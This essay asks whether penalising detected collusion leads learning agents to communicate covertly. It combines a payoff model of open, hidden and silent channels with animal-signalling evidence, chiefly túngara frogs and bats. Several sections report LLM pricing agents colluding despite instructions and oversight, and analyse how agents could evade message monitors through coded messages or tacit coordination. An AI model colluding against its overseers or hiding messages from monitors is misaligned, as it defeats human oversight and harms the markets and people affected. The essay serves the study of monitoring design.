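# Does monitoring pressure select for covert communication between learning agents?

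## What does it mean for monitoring to select for covert communication?

Communication is covert when the intended receiver can use the information but an eavesdropper does not recognize that it is being passed. Biologists see the pressures behind it in animals whose calls attract predators as well as mates. The subject matters in AI safety because agents might collude, meaning that they coordinate towards a goal that their overseer or the rules forbid. One proposed safeguard is to read the agents' messages to each other and penalize any collusion found in them. The penalty may end the collusion, or the agents may continue to collude and change only their messages.

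Suppose two pricing agents, programs that set prices for rival sellers, can send each other messages. Each agent's reward grows with its seller's profit. A monitor reads the messages, and both agents lose reward whenever it finds an agreement to keep prices high.

The two agents could respond to monitoring in several ways. They may stop coordinating and compete, as the overseer intended. They may send fewer messages, so that there is less to detect. They may move to a medium that the monitor does not inspect, or stay in the open one and use messages with a hidden meaning that only the two of them know. They may stop sending messages and coordinate by watching each other's prices. Or they may carry on as before and accept the penalty, if the gain from high prices exceeds it. Only moving to an uninspected medium and using coded messages count as covert communication, but the monitor's log can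 look equally clean whether the agents have stopped coordinating, cut back on messages or begun communicating covertly.

Some of these responses have already appeared in agents built on large language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of agents set up to value long-run profit held prices above the competitive level. When plainly instructed not to collude, such pairs priced 29% below that level. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) gave their agents no way to send messages. Each agent saw its rivals' last prices and its own results over 300 rounds of a simulated market, in which two competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and two perfectly colluding ones about 1.92. All three proprietary models in the study priced above the competitive level, against one rival and against two. A monitor that reads messages cannot catch this tacit coordination,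 because the agents send none.

The evidence from animals is just as mixed. *How enemies shape communication systems* (Bernal and Page, 2022) reports that some species of katydids, relatives of crickets, fall silent when they hear a hunting bat, while others keep calling. In a chorus of bush-crickets or cicadas, males threatened by parasitic insects may even do better by singing faster and louder, because a male that finds a mate sooner can stop singing sooner.

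### Signals, cues and who is listening

The sender is the animal or agent that produces a signal or message, and the intended receiver is the one whose response benefits the sender. In the pricing case, each agent plays both parts in turn. An eavesdropper is an animal that exploits a signal meant for another, such as a bat that finds its prey by the prey's mating call. A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects agents' messages or behaviour for an overseer. Monitoring pressure is the loss of fitness (for an animal) or reward (for an agent) that a sender suffers when an eavesdropper or monitor notices it.

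Whether a message is covert depends on who is listening. A private channel is a medium that the intended receiver can sense but the eavesdropper cannot, or senses poorly. For example, a sound too high for one predator to hear is no longer private if a predator with better hearing is nearby. A coded message is different because the monitor can read the whole text and misses only its second meaning.

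Animals also give away a lot of information without signalling. An owl can locate a mouse by its rustling in dry leaves, but the rustle is a by-product of walking. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, calls such inadvertent information a "cue" and reserves "signal" for a stimulus that an animal produces in order to inform a receiver. A cue can become a signal when an individual happens to slightly exaggerate a movement that others already watch for, and both sides benefit. Over generations, the display and the attention to it grow together, and this joint change in sender and receiver is called co-adaptation.

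A price can also change from a cue into a message. A seller posts it for customers, but the rival agent reads it too, so it starts as a cue. Agents that coordinate tacitly respond to prices simply as prices. The price carries a message once an agent varies it to tell the rival something, or because training has rewarded the variation for its effect on the rival. A monitor that reads only text will miss that message. The distinction is clear enough in theory, but it could be very hard to draw in a real market, where both agents constantly adjust to each other.

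### Selection, in populations and in training

Selection is any process that makes some variants more common because they did better. In evolution, the variants are heritable and doing better means leaving more offspring. Suppose that some males of an insect species call often and others rarely, that sons call about as often as their fathers, and that bats catch more of the frequent callers before they mate. The next generation will contain a larger share of quiet males, even though no insect has changed its behaviour or understood anything about bats.

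Reinforcement learning (RL) does something similar inside a single agent. The agent has a policy, a set of probabilities for its possible actions. After the agent acts and receives a reward, the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make whatever preceded a high reward more probable, regardless of why the reward was high. If a pricing agent happens to phrase an agreement oddly, the monitor overlooks it and profits follow, training can make the odd phrasing somewhat more probable.

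The resemblance is close enough to write down. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that drawing a random individual from a population, where each type makes up a certain share, is the same operation as drawing an action from a policy that gives each action that probability. Biologists describe how such shares change with the replicator equation:

*rate of change of a variant's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)*

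Suppose agents make readable agreements 60% of the time and send nothing the other 40%, and the penalty has reduced the payoff of an agreement to 1, while the payoff of silence is 2. The average payoff is 1.4. The share of agreements then changes at a rate of 0.6 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.24, and the share of silence grows at the same rate. A coded message that no agent has tried has a share of zero, which makes its rate of change zero too, so selection alone will never produce it, however high its payoff would be.

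Novelty has to come from something else, which is mutation in evolution and exploration in RL, where the learner occasionally tries actions that do not look best. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the equation for one standard kind of learner, which updates its estimates for all its actions at once and chooses among them with some randomness. The equation contains the replicator term, changed only by a scaling factor, and a second term that acts like mutation by pulling the policy towards trying all actions equally. The match is approximate for plain Q-learning, a common method that updates only the estimate for the action just taken. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) cites a closer match in cross learning, a simple RL rule that follows the replicator equation more and more closely as its learning steps shrink.

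Those results concern small games with a fixed set of actions. The selection account is less precise for systems like language models, which compose their messages word by word. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines cognitive patterns as any computations inside the network that influence its behavior. RL strengthens the patterns whose actions lead to reward. A pattern can gain influence this way without representing the reward, let alone aiming at it, so an agent could learn to send coded messages without having anything like a wish to hide.

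Besides escaping the penalty, a hidden message must bring the sender more reward than silence would, and it brings none until a receiver has learned to use it.

### Concealment that an agent reasons its way to

An agent can also hide its messages because it has reasoned that it should. A language model told in its instructions that someone is monitoring it may conclude, in its chain of thought (the text it produces before answering), that it should word its messages differently. This reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters, so a fresh copy starts from the same point and may or may not hide its messages, depending on its own reasoning.

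An agent that reasons its way to concealment is making a deliberate choice, though people often describe this as selection. The two can mix. If training rewards episodes in which the agent reasoned its way to concealment, that reasoning becomes more common, and the agent then chooses concealment each time because selection has favoured that choice. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on cognitive patterns, acknowledges that the original account left out reflection and deliberation, which may be the main source of an AI's motives. It also stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can come from different motives and lead to very different behaviour after release.

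The difference would show in the pricing agents when the monitor changes. An agent with a trained habit of odd phrasing will probably keep it, whether or not the new monitor can decode it. An agent that understands what the monitor is for may look for another way to evade it. Experimenters can partly distinguish the two by freezing the parameters. If concealment appears in the first episode, before any training with the penalty, the penalty cannot have selected for it.

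### Watched, penalized, or trained on the verdict

A good deal of muddle comes from using "monitoring" for situations that put quite different pressures on an agent.

If an agent is monitored but never penalised for what the monitor finds, there is no monitoring pressure to select for covert communication. An agent that knows about the monitor may still act differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend testing for this directly by changing only what the agent's instructions state about monitoring and checking whether its behaviour changes. They regard such sensitivity as a precondition for hidden collusion. That seems right for an agent that chooses to conceal, but doubtful for one that acquired a code in training, which it might go on using whether or not it believed anybody was reading.

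Alternatively, an agent that the monitor catches may lose something without any change to its parameters. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this type, the closest to the opening case. It simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models, in runs of 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, which put the competitive price at $90. The sellers could message one another. In the monitored condition, the experimenters warned them that colluders would lose their trading licences, and another language model scored their messages for collusion every round. The top score triggered a permanent limit on the length of all sellers' messages.

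The average trade price was $90.52 without this oversight and $86.24 with it. The experimenters also tried a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that failed to keep their margins up. Under that threat, oversight made almost no difference: the price was $96.26 without it and $96.16 with it. One reading is that the sellers accepted the risk of punishment for the sake of profit. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that the threat may have made each seller reluctant to lower its price, which would not require collusion. The sellers kept notes from round to round, but nobody trained them on any of this, so any changes in their behavior came from reasoning about their situation.

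Finally, the monitor's verdict may feed into training. Penalties then lower the reward used to update the agents' parameters, so training can select for behavior that avoids them. Reid and colleagues warn against optimizing agents in this way on a monitor that reads their messages, which they say will encourage tacit and hidden collusion in place of open collusion. They report no experiment of their own on this.

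The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses invented numbers to show how training against a test differs from using it only to filter finished systems. Suppose that 10% of the AI systems a developer trains are aligned, meaning they want what the developer intended, and that a test passes 90% of the aligned systems and fails 90% of the rest. If the developer uses the test only after training and discards the systems that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned systems out of every 100 will pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains against the test, and a small change is enough to get a misaligned system through it, that chance probably stays near 10%, because training has taught the misaligned systems to pass.

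This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the test is easy to circumvent. The contrast is also less sharp in practice, because a developer who discards failures and uses their scores to decide what to try next is still selecting, only more slowly and with far fewer trials. The essay acknowledges this but argues that the resulting distortion is much smaller.

These distinctions hardly arise for animals. When a predator eats a cricket, the cricket leaves no more offspring, so the same event is both the penalty and the selection. With artificial agents, the overseer decides whether a penalty also affects selection.

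### The test

From here on, "monitoring pressure selects for covert communication" means that covert communication becomes more common with the penalty than in a matched condition without it, and that the intended receiver still acts on the information. The matched condition has the same starting agents, task, media and amount of training, and differs only in the penalty. For animals, the nearest equivalent is comparing similar populations that live with and without the eavesdropper.

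The comparison is needed because a hidden channel may form for reasons unrelated to the penalty, so finding one in monitored agents is weak evidence that the penalty caused it. The comparison should measure how often covert communication occurs, because its share of all agreements can rise even when its frequency does not. Suppose that in 100 episodes 50 contain readable agreements and 5 contain coded ones, and that the penalty eliminates the readable ones but leaves the coded ones unchanged. Coded agreements rise from 9% of all agreements to 100%, but there are still 5 of them. The penalty has suppressed open collusion without selecting for covert communication.

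The condition about the receiver prevents a different mistake, that of counting a message as communication when the receiver ignores it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games with a message channel. They found cases in which one agent's messages carried information about what it would do next, but the other agent ignored them. They call sending such informative messages "positive signaling" and responding to messages "positive listening". They had expected positive signaling to depend on positive listening, but it also occurred without it. An odd pattern in monitored agents' messages could likewise be a leftover cue that no other agent uses.

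The metals market does not pass this test. Its matched conditions are good evidence that the oversight package lowered prices when sellers faced no threats over their margins. After the length limit was introduced, sellers kept trying to coordinate with the few characters they had left, and Agrawal and colleagues note that some of these attempts could count as secret collusion. But the limit itself forced the messages into that short form, and only monitored sellers faced it. Their asking prices also drifted further apart, which suggests that the messages were of little use to the receivers. And since the models' parameters never changed, there was no selection for the penalty to influence.

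## When does a penalty make a hidden channel pay better than silence?

A small payoff model shows when hiding messages is the best choice for a sender facing a penalty, and when silence is. The model is made up for illustration, and its numbers for the two channels don't come from any experiment.

*value of a channel = B·q − C·d − k*

B is what the sender gains when coordination succeeds, and q is the chance that the intended receiver understands the message. C is the penalty, and d is the chance that the eavesdropper or monitor detects the message. The last term, k, is what the sender loses by using the channel, even if nobody else is listening, such as the energy a katydid uses to shake the plant it sits on. Silence is worth 0.

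If B is 10 for the same two pricing agents, the open channel is worth 10 − 0.8C, because the rival understands every message, the monitor detects 80% of them, and sending costs nothing. The hidden channel is worth 5 − 0.1C, because the rival understands only 60% of messages, each one costs 1 to send, and the monitor detects 10%.

| Penalty (C) | Open channel | Hidden channel | Silence | Best choice |
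|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Open |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | Open |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Hidden |
| 20 | −6 | 3 | 0 | Hidden |
| 60 | −38 | −1 | 0 | Silence |

The open channel is best for the agents when the penalty is below about 7.1, the hidden channel is best between about 7.1 and 50, and silence is best above 50.

If raising the penalty from 5 to 20 moved the agents to the hidden channel, the monitor would catch 10 of every 100 messages instead of 80. Successful coordination would fall only from 100 to 60, so an overseer who looked only at detections could easily overestimate how much collusion had fallen. Without a hidden channel, the agents would stop at a penalty of 12.5, where the open channel's value reaches zero. Between 12.5 and 50, the hidden channel therefore allows some collusion that the penalty would otherwise have ended.

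Fairly modest changes remove the hidden channel's advantage. If the monitor improves to detect 60% of hidden messages, the hidden channel becomes worthless at a penalty of 8.3, when the open one is still worth 3.3, so the hidden channel is never the best choice. The agents collude openly up to a penalty of 12.5 and then stop. If the monitor is unchanged but B falls to 1, a hidden message loses 0.4 on average before any penalty, because the gain from coordinating doesn't cover the cost of sending. Open messages are worth sending up to a penalty of 1.25, and above that silence is best.

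### The general condition

Dividing a channel's value without a penalty, B·q − k, by its detection chance d gives its break-even penalty, the penalty at which it is worth nothing. Suppose that the open channel pays when there is no penalty, and that the hidden channel is worth less than the open one at that point. Then the hidden channel is the best choice at some penalty only if its break-even penalty is the higher of the two:

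*(B·q − k)/d for the hidden channel > (B·q − k)/d for the open channel*

This is because the value of each channel falls linearly as the penalty rises. If the hidden channel breaks even at a higher penalty than the open one, it still has positive value when the open channel's value reaches zero, so at that penalty it beats both open messages and silence. If it breaks even at the same penalty or a lower one, its value starts below the open channel's and never exceeds it while the hidden channel is still better than silence. In the original example, the hidden channel breaks even at a penalty of 50 and the open one at 12.5. The hidden channel's break-even penalty drops to 8.3 with the better monitor and is negative with the smaller benefit.

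A channel can therefore be harder to detect and still be useless. The hidden channel in the example is worth half as much as the open one before any penalty, so hiding can pay only if the monitor detects hidden messages less than half as often as open ones, or less than 40% of the time. B matters here only because of the sending cost, k. If neither channel had a sending cost, B would cancel out and the condition would compare q/d for the two channels. With a sending cost of 1, a penalty can favour hiding only if B is above roughly 2.1. An overseer, unlike a bat, may be able to change B and d as well as C.

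Even without a penalty, agents have reason to use the hidden channel if it is worth more than the open one. For simplicity, the model assumes that colluders keep the gains from an agreement even after the monitor catches it, that d is fixed, and that the receiver gains by responding.

### Covert signals among people

The closest published work to this calculation is Smaldino and Turner's *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, which concerns people who want allies, but not opponents, to recognize their politics. It defines an overt identity signal as one broadcast to all possible receivers, and a covert one as encrypted so that only similar people are likely to perceive what it reveals about the sender. A covert signal is therefore a coded message in the sense used here.

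Earlier models by Smaldino and colleagues treat such signalling as cultural evolution, in which people copy the habits of those who do well. van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, summarize the result: covert signals can do better than overt ones when people are likely to deal with others unlike themselves, and when those dealings become harmful once the difference is known. The earlier models assumed that outsiders never perceive a covert signal. This is equivalent to setting d to zero in the payoff model, so if a hidden channel is better than silence without a penalty, it remains better however large the penalty is.

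van der Does and colleagues dropped that assumption and measured how covert the signals really were. They collected tweets from politically engaged American accounts in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election and asked people from different political groups to rate them. A tweet counted as more covert if the author's own side and the other side responded to it very differently. In the main experiment, 481 participants then chose which tweets to share with an audience of ten. Each like earned them a cent, and each dislike cost them either half a cent or a cent.

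The covert tweets turned out to be only slightly covert. The researchers estimated that an overt tweet got its expected response, a like from an ally or a dislike from an opponent, about 80% of the time. For a covert tweet the figures were 60% for likes and 50% for dislikes. If *h* is the share of opponents in the audience and *c* the cost of a dislike in cents, their model gives these expected earnings per tweet:

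*overt: 0.8 × [10(1 − h) − 10h·c]*

*covert: 0.6 × 10(1 − h) − 0.5 × 10h·c*

This is the payoff model with different labels. B is the number of allies, C is the number of opponents times the cost of a dislike, and k is zero. The condition therefore compares q/d, which is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for covert tweets and 0.8/0.8 = 1 for overt ones, so covert tweets narrowly meet the condition. If a dislike costs one cent, covert tweets are the best choice only when opponents make up between 40% and about 55% of the audience. If it costs half a cent, the range is about 57% to 71%. Above either range, a participant would earn more by sharing nothing.

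The published model compares only covert with overt tweets, so it predicts covert signalling whenever there are enough opponents. Participants seemed to consider silence as well. As the number of opponents rose from one to nine, a larger proportion of the tweets they shared were covert, but they also shared about 5.4 fewer tweets in total. They mostly dropped overt tweets and kept a few covert ones, so much of the rise in the covert share reflects people saying less. Van der Does and colleagues suggest that future models should include the decision whether to signal at all.

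Doubling the cost of a dislike had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against an effect of penalties, because the change put at most 20 cents at stake and the model predicted only a small difference. Audience make-up also made no difference when the "opponents" were more moderate or more radical members of the participant's own party. Participants got no feedback between rounds, so the experiment shows people anticipating an audience's reaction but does not show selection.

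### Starting a code that nobody else knows

The example's q of 0.6 for the hidden channel assumes that the receiver already knows the code. The first sender to switch has no such receiver, so its q is close to zero, but it still bears the sending cost and risks the penalty. At a penalty of 20, it loses about 3 per message. An open message loses 6, but silence loses nothing, so selection favours silence even though both agents would do better if they switched together.

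At a penalty of 20, a hidden message is better than silence once q, the chance that the receiver understands it, exceeds 0.3. If receivers who know the code understand 60% of messages and the others understand none, at least half of all receivers must know it before the average sender breaks even. Receivers, in turn, gain nothing from learning the code until someone uses it. A population can therefore remain indefinitely with nobody using the code, or with everybody using it.

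This threshold falls and then rises as the penalty grows. At a penalty of 8, the open channel is still worth 3.6, and a hidden message needs a q of 0.54 to do better. At 12.5, the open channel is worth nothing, and a q of about 0.23 is enough. The threshold then climbs to 0.6 at a penalty of 50, because the occasional detected message incurs a much larger penalty. A moderate penalty could therefore make a hidden code easier to start than a light or severe one.

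In simulated evolution too, communication can last under conditions where it can't begin. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, modelled a sender that knows something useful, such as whether it has found food, and a receiver that can respond or not. Food was present half the time. The sender lost 1 point by signalling, and the receiver lost 1 point by responding. If the receiver responded when there was food, each animal got a payoff, which Noble varied between runs. Populations of 100 evolved for 500 generations. When they started with honest senders and trusting receivers, communication lasted wherever both payoffs were greater than 1.

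Populations that started out silent developed communication in far fewer cases. They did so when the receiver's payoff for a successful response was 2, but not when it was 3 or more. At 3, a receiver that always responds earns 0.5 on average without any signal, so receivers responded every time and senders had no reason to signal. This obstacle differs from an unknown code, but either can leave a population stuck without communication that would benefit it.

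Senders can avoid the problem if they and their receivers already share a convention. van der Does and colleagues cite George W. Bush's remarks opposing the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery. Most listeners found the remarks uncontroversial, but many evangelical conservatives saw that ruling as a moral parallel to *Roe v. Wade*, which upheld the right to abortion, and heard a commitment to overturn *Roe*. They already made this association, so nobody had to learn a new code. Agents built on the same language model may similarly have less to learn, since they share whatever associations the model picked up in training.

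Receivers may also be responsive for reasons unrelated to communication. In one variant of the simulation, Noble rewarded receivers separately for reacting to weak signals, as if the same senses also helped them find food. Communication then evolved much more reliably, and even evolved in cases where responding to the signal was bad for the receiver. A pricing agent that already reacts to every detail of its rival's behaviour could likewise make it easier for a new code to develop.

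Agents can also move to a hidden channel gradually. If each message differs only slightly from the last, the receiver can adapt and q never drops to zero. But d also falls gradually, so the early versions are almost as easy to detect as the open message. Selection will reverse any small step that doesn't itself increase reward.

Agents also have to find a shared code through exploration, and theory at first suggests that they can. In a Lewis signalling game, the sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal, and both players win if the receiver's action fits the state. Signals have no meaning at the start. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, describes simple versions in which replicator dynamics lead to a shared convention from almost every starting point. Any accidental match between signals and actions slightly raises the payoff, and selection reinforces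 it.

Those simple games have no penalty, no sending cost and no open channel to compete with. When these are added, a small accidental match is no longer enough. Suppose a pricing agent tries a coded message in 5% of episodes, and its rival independently has a 5% chance of responding correctly. Both happen in one episode out of 400. The sender's attempts succeed one time in 20, so each is worth 0.5 − 1 − 0.1C on average, a loss at any penalty. Longer training produces more coincidences, but it also gives the sender more time to learn that coded messages lose on average. Unless the receiver learns unusually fast from the few successes, this kind of exploration will probably end in silence.

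*Dynamics of covert signaling* (2025) argues that covert signals may not stay covert for long when people have an incentive to detect one another's group membership. The anti-Biden phrase "Let's go Brandon", which van der Does and colleagues mention, started as an insiders' joke and became widely known. In the payoff model, d rises as a code becomes familiar. Once d passes 0.4 in the example, the hidden channel is not the best choice at any penalty. Senders who want to stay covert then need a new code and have to solve the discovery problem again.

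### Quiet signals with no eavesdropper

Cooperation alone can make signals quiet, so a faint or subtle signal is not reliable evidence that something is listening in. In 1984 the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that the form of a signal depends on whether sender and receiver want the same thing. If a sender is trying to manipulate a reluctant receiver, the receiver evolves resistance and the sender evolves louder displays that take more effort to overcome it. If both benefit from the response, the receiver is eager to pick up the signal, and selection favours the lowest-effort signal it can still detect. Krebs and Dawkins called such signals "conspiratorial whispers".

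The colluding agents in this argument are saving energy. In the payoff model, they choose the channel with the lowest k because q remains high anyway, and the penalty does not affect their choice.

Noble tested Krebs and Dawkins's verbal argument. In a version of the game with a soft signal and a loud one that reduced the sender's payoff by twice as much, only the soft signal could be part of a stable system. In a version where signals could take any strength, they reduced the sender's payoff least when both sides gained a lot. But when the receiver barely gained, it ignored weak signals, and senders gave up more payoff than the information required. Lasting communication never evolved in these basic games when the two sides' interests conflicted, so the arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers did not appear either. Noble concluded that soft signals and loud displays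 both evolve, but only where both sides benefit.

Real animals fit the pattern loosely. Hurd (2010) points out in *Honest Signaling* that toxic prey use conspicuous signals, although they and their predators have little conflict over whether the predator should eat them. Hurd also notes that the signals that burden the sender least, whose meaning is purely conventional, seem most likely to occur in aggressive encounters, where conflict looks greatest. But even rivals usually share an interest in avoiding a fight that could injure them.

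A sender may also need to be conspicuous because the receiver has to find it. *Attention-Seeking Displays* (Számadó, 2015) added a search stage to a standard signalling game and found that displays whose only function is to attract attention can be evolutionarily stable. Male spotted bowerbirds, for example, decorate their display sites with white bones that attract females from a distance, while glass ornaments determine which male a female chooses. A less visible display might lower d for such a male, but it would also lower q. Pricing agents that already exchange messages don't have to find each other, so this reason to be conspicuous doesn't apply to them.

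Eavesdropping is a separate explanation for quiet signals. Dabelsteen, McGregor and colleagues (1998) argue in *Quiet song in song birds* that birds in courtship and territorial disputes are vulnerable to predators and to neighbours who listen in, and that this would select for songs that carry only a short way. In this explanation, the penalty favours quiet song through C and d.

Being overheard gives a sender reason to hide only if it harms the sender. Hornbills respond to monkeys' alarm calls about crowned eagles, which also hunt hornbills, but ignore their calls about leopards, which rarely threaten hornbills. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023) cite this example in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* and model when such eavesdropping should evolve. Their model assumes that the eavesdropper does not affect the caller, so the penalty C is zero and the caller has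 no reason to hide.

Birds might sing softly to save energy or to avoid eavesdroppers, and we can't tell which from a recording. If the eavesdroppers disappear and the birds had been singing softly to avoid them, louder song should spread over the generations, provided that it reaches more of the intended receivers. Song should stay soft if the birds were only saving energy.

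## Do eavesdropping bats make frogs call less conspicuously?

Biologists studying the túngara frog, a small frog of Central and South America, can test an eavesdropper and an intended receiver with the same recordings. Males gather at ponds at night and call for females, and the fringe-lipped bat hunts them by those calls. Forest males, which live among the bats, make simpler calls than males in towns, where the bats are rare. But the bats can still hear and recognize the simpler calls.

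The call starts with a vowel-like "whine", and the male may follow it with up to seven short "chucks". A whine alone is a simple call, and a whine with chucks is a complex one. The most common call in the wild has a single chuck.

Calling can be very dangerous for a frog. Ryan, Tuttle and Taft (1981), in *The Costs and Benefits of Frog Chorusing Behavior*, watched a pond on Barro Colorado Island in Panama through a night-vision scope. In 14.3 hours over seven nights, they saw bats eat 95 frogs, opossums eat 18 and a larger species of frog eat 15. On the night with the smallest chorus, which averaged 44 frogs, predators took 15 in under two hours. Bats were abundant at this pond, so predation may have been heavier there than at most ponds, although bats had also come to speakers playing frog calls at many other sites on the island.

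In some frog species, a silent male waits near a caller and intercepts the females that approach. Ryan and colleagues knew of no such tactic in túngara frogs, so a male that stays silent all night to avoid the bats gives up his chance of mating that night.

He can, however, call in a large, noisy chorus. Larger choruses did not lose more frogs per hour, so each male's hourly risk was much lower, at about 19% in the chorus of 44 and 1.5% in one of 425. Seven nights is a small sample, but the mating odds also favored larger choruses. At a second pond, a curve the researchers fitted to a season's counts implies about 13 females per 100 males in a chorus of 20, and 22 per 100 in a chorus of 80.

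### Why the chucks persist

Merlin Tuttle and Michael Ryan showed in 1981 that the bats find frogs by their calls. A year later, according to the *Trachops cirrhosus* entry in BioAcoustica, an online archive of wildlife sound, they and Stanley Rand reported that the bats, like female túngara frogs, strongly prefer complex calls to simple ones. The chucks that make a call complex also make the caller easier to find, the biologist Rachel Page told Smithsonian Magazine (2014). A male could presumably make himself safer by leaving chucks out, but he would be less attractive to females.

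Karin Akre and colleagues tested how bats and female frogs compare calls (*Research team finds species share perceptual capabilities that affect how communication evolves*, 2011). They put wild-caught female frogs in a sound chamber and alternately played two calls, with different numbers of chucks, from speakers on opposite sides. They counted a female as choosing a call when she came within 10 cm of its speaker. They gave the bats a similar test.

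Females and bats both preferred the call with more chucks, and the strength of their preference depended on the ratio between the two calls' chuck counts. This is Weber's law, under which animals compare stimuli by proportion rather than absolute difference. One extra chuck gives a male twice as many as a neighbour who gives one, but only 17% more than a neighbour who gives six. The ratio accounted for 84% of the variation in the females' preferences and 74% in the bats'.

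Neighbouring males also tend to match each other, so the difference between them stays at about one chuck as their calls become more elaborate. Each further chuck then adds less attraction, but also less risk. If the risk had instead grown with every chuck while the attraction shrank, bats could have limited the number of chucks. Hamilton Farris, one of the researchers, concluded that the females' perception limits the calls, rather than bat predation.

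This conclusion holds for a bat choosing between two males it can already hear. A two-speaker test can't show whether a more elaborate call also attracts bats from further away. Similar preferences also don't mean similar stakes, since a túngara male mates at most once a night and a bat can kill him. The argument is weakest for the first chuck, where the proportional change is largest, so bats could well affect how often males add any chucks at all, even if they have little influence on whether a male gives six or seven.

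Farris suggested that judging signals by ratio could favour new kinds of signal, because adding more of the old kind eventually makes little difference. A new signal could then appear without pressure from an eavesdropper.

A more recent experiment, however, found that the number of chucks alone had no detectable effect on females or bats. In *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness*, Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues (2025) tested 32 females and five bats with calls accompanied by the water ripples that a real frog makes. Each choice was between an average male and one whose calling differed from the average. An increase of one standard deviation in call rate multiplied the odds that a female would choose the male by 2.6 and the odds that a bat would by 1.4.

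The researchers think the ripples may have changed how much weight the animals gave to chucks. They also played calls with no more than two chucks, so longer strings weren't tested. Still, females in both experiments favored a conspicuous feature of the call that also attracted bats. Females responded more strongly than bats to call rate, which may help explain why males keep calling fast. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the females heard only the more extreme recordings and the bats heard the full set.

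### Falling silent, and the ripples that remain

In the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Risky ripples* (2014), Page explains that a male túngara frog's first defence against a passing bat is to stop calling. The frog later resumes the same call, so he is briefly silent rather than signalling covertly.

Males also adjust how elaborate their calls are from moment to moment. In *Ripple effects in a communication network*, Leavell, Pantoja-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) put single males in a pool and played them a neighbour's call together with its ripples. The males added about 0.64 chucks per call compared with a silent control period. They typically gave about one chuck per call without any playback, so they don't reserve chucks entirely for competition. But by adding more only when he has a rival to outdo, a male avoids some risk when the extra chucks would gain him little.

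Silence only partly protects the frog, because he calls while floating and his movements send ripples across the pond. The ripples continue for several seconds after he stops calling, so a bat that detects them by echolocation can still find him.

Rival males use the ripples as well. In experiments reported in UT Austin's *Bats Use Water Ripples to Hunt Frogs* (2014), researchers played males a call with or without ripples. Each male defends a circle about 15 cm across. When the call with ripples came from outside this circle, he called more than twice as fast as he did in response to the sound alone. When it came from inside, he called less and often stopped, deflating his vocal sac, apparently preparing to fight or flee.

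It is less certain how much the bats depend on ripples in practice. The 2014 experiments indicated that bats prefer calls with ripples, but in 2025 Leavell and colleagues found no direct evidence that bats used the ripples. However, their experiment always combined the call with its ripples, so it could not separate the effects of the two. They also suggest that ripples may matter more in a cluttered forest than in a flight cage, where the bat's task is simple.

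A male can make himself less conspicuous by calling from water only a few millimetres deep, where predation risk is lower. Halfwerk, Smit and colleagues (2017), in *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal*, lowered the water under calling males. The males could not float as well or fully inflate their vocal sacs, so their calls became quieter and less complex, and females found them less attractive. In the payoff model, shallow water reduces both d, the chance of detection, and the benefit of calling. It could still be the better choice where bats are common, but it does not give the male a channel that only females can hear.

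### Calling just after a neighbour

The pug-nosed tree frog, another Panamanian species that the fringe-lipped bat hunts, defends itself by timing its calls. When one male calls, his neighbours follow within milliseconds. In Purdue University's *Outsmarting the enemy* (2020), the biologist Henry Legett compares this quick response to a reflex.

The followers benefit from an illusion called the precedence effect. People who hear two short sounds in quick succession perceive both as coming from the source of the first. Legett, Hemingway and Bernal (2020), in *Prey exploits the auditory illusions of eavesdropping predators*, tested whether bats and blood-sucking midges, which also find frogs by their calls, experience the same illusion. They played closely timed calls to both, and to female frogs, in the laboratory and the field. The bats and midges were more attracted to the leading call, while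 the female frogs were less susceptible to the illusion.

A follower can therefore reduce his risk without losing much of his appeal to females. The leader gets no such protection, and Legett wonders why any male calls first. He suggests that a male who leads on one occasion may get to follow on another.

The defence depends on females tolerating it. In many other frogs, females have strong preferences about the fine timing of calls, so a male that called just behind his neighbour could lose mates. Legett found weaker preferences in pug-nosed females, and *Synchronized mating signals in a communication network* (Legett, Page and Bernal, 2019) argues that this relaxed selection by females is key to how synchronized calling evolved and persists. If females in a population strongly favoured the leading call, synchronized calling might never evolve there, even with just as many bats.

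Legett and colleagues describe the result as acoustic crypsis, or camouflage in sound. This hides the follower's location, but the bat still recognizes that a frog is calling, and the sound leads it to the chorus. The mating signal is therefore not covert by the definition used here.

The same frogs also lower their risk by choosing where and when to call. They prefer to call near waterfalls, where the noise helps hide their calls from bats, Smithsonian Magazine reports. They also call more on bright moonlit nights, when they can see bats more easily. Calling near waterfalls is closer to concealment than calling in moonlight, but the noise presumably makes the frogs harder for females to hear too. Neither habit resembles the switch some katydids make from song to vibrations in the plants they sit on.

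### One male's defence changes his rival's call

Midges also attack túngara frogs, and hundreds can descend on a calling male within half an hour. He swats at them with his arms and legs, which leaves him less time to call, so he calls less often and produces fewer chucks. The swats send ripples across the water, and a neighbouring male responds to them much as he would to ripples from a competitor's call.

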